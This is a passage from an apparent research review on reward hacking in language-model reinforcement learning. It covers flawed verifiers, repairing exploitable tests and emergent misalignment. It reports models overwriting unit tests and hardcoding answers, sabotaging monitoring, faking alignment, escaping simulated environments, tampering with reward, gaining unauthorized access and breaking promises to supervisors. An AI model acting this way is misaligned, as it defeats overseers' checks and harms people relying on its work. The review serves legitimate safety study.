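| Hard to check, reward model only | 55.1% | 53.7% |
| Hard to check, verifier only | 47.4% | 54.2% |
| Hard to check, HERO | 56.8% | 56.5% |

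Adding the two rewards with fixed weights worked less well than HERO, scoring at most 58.7% on the easy-to-check tests. HERO also had the highest averages with a weaker 8-billion-parameter model, by 2.0 to 5.6 points. A 72-billion-parameter reward model was not clearly better than the usual 7-billion-parameter one.

Using the reward model alone was risky. On the hard-to-check problems, the average score it gave rose from below 5 to above 40 by step 150, while accuracy on MATH-500 fell from about 75% at step 50 to almost zero. The 55.1% in the table presumably comes from a checkpoint before accuracy collapsed.

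When every rollout in a group fails, HERO's verifier no longer limits the reward model's influence. GRPO's normalization cancels α in these groups, as it cancels the weight of any small bonus, so the reward model alone determines the update. HERO also multiplies all the rewards for a prompt by a weight that depends on how much the reward model's scores vary. Tao and colleagues credit this weight with raising accuracy on the easy-to-check tests from 60.8% to 62.0%. But GRPO's division by the standard deviation would cancel this weight too, so either the training code departed from the paper's formula or the gain has another cause.

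The verifier's own errors remain too. A right answer that it rejects still earns less than any answer it accepts, including a hack.

Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026), in *VeriGate*, use a process reward model only when every rollout fails. Groups with both right and wrong answers use ordinary GRPO, and groups in which every answer is right produce no update. When all the rollouts fail, the method credits each step with its own score and the scores of the steps after it. If $r_{i,k}$ is the score of step $k$ in rollout $i$, which has $S_i$ steps, then

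$$c_{i,j} = \sum_{k=j}^{S_i} r_{i,k}, \qquad A_{i,j} = \frac{c_{i,j}-\operatorname{mean}(c)}{\operatorname{std}(c)}$$

where the mean and the standard deviation cover every step of every rollout in the group. The table shows accuracy for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. Here the "gate" is the rule that the process reward model counts only when all rollouts fail, and AMC is a math competition.

| Reward | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AMC |
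|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier only | 71.1% | 39.8% | 15.1% |
| Process reward model, one score per response | 31.2% | 14.2% | 3.6% |
| The same, with the gate | 71.0% | 39.6% | 25.3% |
| VeriGate's step scores, without the gate | 67.7% | 34.0% | 7.2% |
| VeriGate | 72.1% | 41.6% | 27.7% |

The gate prevented nearly all the damage on GSM8K, even with the simpler score. But the process reward model did not harm every policy. A 7-billion-parameter model reached 92.0% accuracy on GSM8K with the process reward model alone and 92.3% with the verifier alone.

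The paper reports that VeriGate improves accuracy by an average of about 20% for the smaller model and 12% for the larger one, based on the relative gains on six tests. Average accuracy rose by 3.0 and 1.6 percentage points, and more than two-thirds of the smaller model's gain came from AMC.

Adding up step scores may also reward long solutions. The first step of a four-step solution gets a cumulative score of 3.6 if each step scores 0.9, while the first step of an eight-step solution gets 4.0 if each step scores only 0.5. Agrawal and colleagues prove that shifting or rescaling all the cumulative scores in a group equally does not change the advantages, but this result does not cover adding steps to one response, which changes only that response's scores. In another comparison, a second process reward model rated the reasoning of a policy trained with VeriGate higher than that of a policy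 trained on process scores alone (0.14 compared with 0.03), but both policies answered correctly less than 2% of the time. VeriGate clearly limits the damage from a flawed process reward model, but it is less clear that a policy trained with it learns to solve problems it had always failed.

### Repairing the tests

Developers can also fix the verifier itself. This doesn't require a new training algorithm, but a repair can introduce errors of its own.

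Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, asked language models to write wrong fixes that pass the tests of 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 22.4% of the tasks, and the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 57.8%, averaged over three runs. Both had seen part of the reference fix, and without it Sonnet 5.5 succeeded on 32.0%. These rates depend on the attacking model as well as on the tests. A passing patch may also be correct, so Rajan counted a patch only if it behaved differently from the reference fix when run. When Sonnet 5.5 had not seen the reference fix, 31% of its passing patches were the same as the reference fix.

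Models produce wrong fixes less often when they are trying to solve the task. Rajan examined 873 solutions that developers had used to fine-tune an open coding agent because the solutions passed the tests. On cases described in the task, 19.4% behaved differently from the reference, and a model reviewer judged 6.9% of the 873 to be wrong fixes. One wrong fix detected the random seeds used in the tests and looked up the answers in a table. Wrong fixes made up 5.4% of a second collection and 2.3% of a third. Even small shares could matter, since two of Khalifa and colleagues' models began cheating widely when about 1.2% of the examples showed cheating. But those cheating examples all showed a trick that works on every problem, while seven of the nine wrong fixes in the third collection were incomplete or broke something else.

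To repair a task, a language model writes a test that should catch a known wrong fix. The program runs the new test on the reference fix and discards the test if the reference fails, which removed 65 of 105 tests. The program must then run the surviving tests on the wrong fix, because the judge model Rajan used could not reliably predict whether they would catch it. Only 31 of the 61 approvals that could be checked by running the code were right. In one experiment, the judge rated seven of eight tasks as repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one. A later version of the procedure produced working tests for 290 of 324 wrong fixes in the first collection.

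The computing costs are low. The attacks and checks on the 49 tasks took $14.36 in model calls, and auditing 400 solutions from the third collection took $2.51. Engineers spent 404 hours, or about 50 minutes per task, repairing or removing 480 tasks from another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. Rajan's attacks still found wrong fixes that passed on 23 of 100 tasks sampled from the repaired version.

For graders that check numbers or tables, Rajan also used a method that needs no language model. A program corrupts the reference output in known ways and checks whether the grader still accepts it. Five of 40 science graders accepted clearly wrong outputs. One checked only the number of rows and the minimum value in each table, so it accepted a table with all the locations missing.

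A new test blocks the wrong fix it was written for, but a policy may find another wrong fix that passes. Tests modeled too closely on one reference solution can also reject other valid fixes. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) reports that 55% of the tasks it judged in SWE-Gym, a set of training tasks for coding agents, had a test that rejects correct fixes. Models trained on the audited tasks scored 2.4 and 2.7 points higher on two benchmarks than models trained on the original ones. Selecting tasks by pass rate brought no such gain. The paper does not settle how to remove false positives or whether repairing flawed tasks works better than dropping them.

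Few studies that repair tests then train a model with them. Rajan did not train one, and cites only one project, Arctic-SWE, that strengthened tests in this kind of environment and reported training gains. Rajan also cites a project that hardened the graders of Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, and cut the success rate of attacks by Claude Opus 5 from 69.9% to 12.1%. A policy in training makes far more attempts than such an attacker, and each success makes the next more likely, so a 12.1% success rate could still be enough for it to learn to cheat.

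### What to measure during training

The training reward cannot reveal hacks, so developers need to measure the true reward on a sample of new responses throughout training. A small sample can miss a gradual decline. For example, with 400 responses and an accuracy near 50%, the standard error is √(0.25/400) = 2.5 percentage points, so a 2-point drop may be due to chance. The method used to measure the true reward should also work differently from the verifier. The responses that Liu and colleagues' policy used to fool its training judge also fooled a second, much larger judge.

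A developer can estimate the true success rate by sampling passing and rejected responses separately. Suppose that 80% of responses pass, and that the developer checks 100 of each kind. If 60 of the passing ones are hacks and 5 of the rejected ones are correct, the true success rate is about 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 33%. The developer can use the same samples to estimate the verifier's false-positive and false-negative rates on the policy's own outputs.

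Developers should measure these rates at the start and end of training, because both can rise as the policy changes. Mahmoud and colleagues found that a growing share of the new credit their weak judge gave was undeserved. In Huang and colleagues' study, rule-based programs rejected more correct answers when the answers came from stronger models.

Lee and colleagues did two runs with the same reward and only one collapsed, so a single run is weak evidence of whether a reward is stable. Comparing rewards therefore requires several seeds, along with the different model families and the random and format baselines that Shao and colleagues recommend.

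Failures can also appear late in training. The policy trained with Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned verifier collapsed only after about 450 iterations. To test a safeguard, developers can first train without it until the policy exploits the verifier, then repeat the run with the safeguard for at least as many steps and compare the true rewards.

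## What else does a model learn from being rewarded for exploits?

A policy that learns to exploit its verifier gets worse at the task, or improves less than it could have. It may also start to misbehave on tasks unrelated to the verifier. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, where training on one narrow kind of bad behavior makes a model behave badly more broadly. Several experiments have produced it by rewarding exploits in programming tasks, though in others the effects were small.

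### Anthropic's study of November 2025

MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a pretrained model hints about how to exploit its reward, then trained it in real programming environments. According to The Decoder, the model learned to cheat and also began to consider harmful goals, cooperate with imagined criminals and pretend to share its developers' aims. The researchers had not trained or instructed it to deceive anyone. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, adds that the model disrupted monitoring and sabotaged safety research.

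Rogero reports that training on human feedback removed the misbehavior from casual chats but not from more complex tasks. A developer who tested the model only in conversation could therefore have missed the problem.

Changing the instructions during training worked better. When the system prompt described the exploits as acceptable, the model still used them, but the misbehavior did not spread to other tasks. Researchers call this inoculation prompting. According to The Decoder, strict prompts against hacking made sabotage and lying more likely. One possible explanation is that rewarding a forbidden exploit also rewards disobedience, while a model that uses a permitted exploit is still following its instructions. Rogero gives a similar explanation but notes that researchers don't fully understand why inoculation works.

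The exploits earned the same reward under both kinds of prompt, so the false reward alone cannot explain the spread. It also matters whether the exploit goes against the model's instructions.

### A replication with repaired tests

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, repeated the experiment with an open-weight model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They used 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests and again gave the model hints about the exploits. To measure misbehavior elsewhere, they averaged ten scores from simulated scenarios. In one scenario, the model could use blackmail to stop a company from installing a system that detects misaligned behavior. In another, it could frame a human colleague to gain influence.

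Misbehavior increased as the model learned to exploit the tests, but not in runs where it never learned to. Training on a version of the environment with the loopholes closed did not increase misbehavior either, which suggests that the exploits caused the increase, rather than reinforcement learning in general. With an inoculation prompt, the model still exploited the tests but misbehaved about as little as models that had never learned the exploits.

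Jose and Stastny also tried to inoculate the model before reinforcement learning by fine-tuning it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. Afterwards, the model spoke favorably of hacking, even when challenged. But once it had learned to exploit the tests, it misbehaved more than models trained without the documents. Its misbehavior scores were between 0.37 and 0.55 in four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 in five runs without the documents. If the documents had no effect, the probability that the four runs with them would have the four highest scores is 1/126, or 0.8%. Part of the difference may have existed before reinforcement learning, because the documents alone had increased misbehavior in the blackmail scenario.

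In another experiment, documents linked reward hacking to particular ethical views, and models that learned to hack did adopt those views, as intended. Jose and Stastny conclude that such documents can create a new association more reliably than they can override an old one. A model's statements about hacking are therefore poor predictors of how learning to hack will change it.

Inoculation prompting may not work on every model either. Jose and Stastny cite a replication by Golechha and colleagues that found no measurable benefit.

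### Loopholes from real training runs

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) describes an experiment in which the company trained a large Claude model on 80 of its own training environments, with loopholes that had not been planted for research. Models had exploited some of these environments during real training runs, and reviewers had found loopholes in the others.

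Anthropic then tested the model in simulated security tasks, some of which drew on real incidents from that summer. A second language model simulated the result of every action, so the first model could not affect real systems. The model tended to break out of its simulated test environment and attack simulated servers, including those of outside organizations. It would also tamper with its own reward function and, to satisfy a grader, give advice on making biological weapons. The same model before this training and several public Claude models misbehaved less.

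This experiment is closer to ordinary training than the earlier ones, but Anthropic used only environments with loopholes. When it reviewed its production environments in the spring, it flagged just over 10% of them, and some of those had faults other than loopholes. The August post also gives no rates of misbehavior. It includes no results for a copy of the model trained on repaired versions of the 80 environments, so some of the change might come from additional reinforcement learning rather than from the exploits.

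Ordinary training has also produced habits that spread beyond the setting where the reward had encouraged them, though these are far less serious than sabotage. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview because the model had begun to address notes to "the reviewer" in its code. It had picked up the habit in environments where the prompt mentioned a reviewer, but continued it on tasks that mentioned none. Rogero describes a similar case at OpenAI, where a reward model for a "nerdy" personality gave higher scores to responses that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. The trained models mentioned them more often, and OpenAI used their outputs to fine-tune new models, which developed the same habit.

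### Does the model follow the grader?

A model might also learn to do whatever it believes the grader rewards, which is more general than learning a particular exploit. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking. A reward-seeking model need not cheat if it believes the grader rewards doing the task as intended. A model can also learn one exploit without becoming reward-seeking.

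With an accurate grader, a reward-seeking model behaves just like one that pursues the intended goal. To tell them apart, the researchers, from OpenAI and Apollo Research, changed what models believed about the grader. They fine-tuned two copies of each model on synthetic documents. In one set, the grader favored a certain programming style, while another party, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, favored the opposite style. In the other set, the preferences were reversed. If $R_1$ is how often a copy uses the style when the grader favors it, and $R_2$ is how often a copy uses it when the other party does, the measure is

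$$\Delta = \ln\frac{R_1}{1-R_1} - \ln\frac{R_2}{1-R_2}$$

A positive value means that the grader's preference has more influence than the other party's.

The researchers applied this measure to four checkpoints from a training run for o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, the grader's influence grew during the run, while the balance between the other parties changed little. The increase was clear on short Python tasks but uncertain on some others.

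Another test measured honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed to complete its task. The documents now described one party as favoring honesty and the other as favoring task completion. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

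The late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents, so the documents in which the grader rewarded completion changed little. Most of the gap came from the model becoming honest when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports, showed a similar pattern.

The model's written reasoning showed less sign of change than its behavior, which Δ measures. On tests designed to detect reward-seeking, the early and late checkpoints both reasoned about the grader in 30% to 32% of responses. Højmark and colleagues cite earlier work in which such reasoning became more common during the o3 run. OpenAI reports that by the end of capability training, the reasoning was sometimes so elaborate that researchers struggled to tell whether the model thought it was in training.

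The o3 results don't show that faulty rewards caused the increase, because learning what a grader rewards is useful even if the grader is accurate. Two models that Redwood Research trained on coding tasks give more direct evidence. Both had learned to earn their reward by modifying the unit tests. For one choice of Python style, the grader's preference shifted the original gpt-oss-120b's behavior by an average of 33 percentage points and the trained version's by 86. For Kimi K2.5, the shift grew from 2 to 15 points. But these comparisons are with the original models, not with copies trained on tests they could not modify, so if ordinary reinforcement learning also increases reward-seeking, as the o3 run suggests, the exploits may explain only part of the increases.

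### Weaker and negative results

In some experiments, even the cheating hardly spread to other kinds of tasks. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained gpt-oss-20b in coding environments with loopholes. On new programming problems that a model could pass only by cheating, the cheating rate rose from 3% to 38%. It rose only slightly on larger software tasks and on short writing tasks with a grading rule that was easy to exploit. One reason may be that the model hadn't learned to cheat as consistently as Jose and Stastny's models, which exploited the tests almost every time by the end of training.

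Khursheed and colleagues also trained versions of the model to follow written rules, including one against gaming evaluations. These versions still learned to cheat on programming problems but cheated less than the original model on the writing tasks. In a separate experiment, the researchers rewarded both the rule-trained versions and the original model for harmful answers to requests in a particular format. The rule-trained versions argued in their reasoning that the rules did not apply for 92% of their harmful answers, compared with 34% for the original model. When a reward conflicts with a model's rules, the model may therefore learn to reinterpret the rules as well as break them.

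EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes many variations of reinforcement learning on exploitable coding tasks. The models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. EleutherAI considered such prompts unrealistic. MacDiarmid's and Jose's experiments both used hints, so they are better evidence of what can happen after a model learns to hack than of how often ordinary training teaches a model to hack. A model can also learn to hack before reinforcement learning begins. Khalifa and colleagues found that a few examples of cheating in the fine-tuning data can be enough.

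Evidence from real incidents is harder to interpret. In its August post, Anthropic suggested that flawed training environments had contributed to incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems during security tests. Its later assessment of four such incidents identified two main problems, recklessness in pursuing the task and biased reasoning about signs that the systems were real. Anthropic found no single cause of the biased reasoning in its training. The bias did not become more common during reinforcement learning runs, which is evidence that the rewards didn't teach it directly. That finding doesn't settle whether rewarded exploits contributed to the recklessness, which resembles what Anthropic saw in the model trained on the 80 environments more closely than the biased reasoning does.

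The assessment also shows why results from simulations should be interpreted cautiously. In a simulated version of one incident, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. The newer models took it only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so they might have behaved differently if they had believed the systems were real. The same uncertainty applies to the August experiment, in which all the attacks were simulated.

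Rogero reports that OpenAI's models had exploited one of the company's internal systems for more than two months before they attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, in July 2026. OpenAI kept training them during that time, which may have reinforced the behavior. But Rogero cites no comparison run that could show how much the training contributed.

### The cost of a false positive

A false positive may do harm beyond reducing accuracy, and how much probably depends on what the policy has to do to earn the reward. For example, a verifier that accepts answers within 10% of the right one rewards careless arithmetic, while one whose tests the policy can overwrite rewards tampering. The results with inoculation prompts suggest that tampering is more likely to lead to other misbehavior, because it usually goes against what the developer has asked for. But none of these experiments compared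 the two kinds of error directly.

Measuring the true reward on the training task does not show whether a model has learned to misbehave on other tasks. A developer might accept a policy that exploits its tests on a few problems because its overall accuracy is still high, without knowing that it has become more likely to deceive people or ignore limits elsewhere. Detecting this requires tests on unrelated tasks. These should include long tasks in which the model takes actions, since Anthropic's model behaved well in casual chats but still misbehaved on complex tasks.

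Inoculation prompting can reduce the spread without repairing the verifier, but it does not restore the lost accuracy, because the model still exploits the tests instead of solving the problem.
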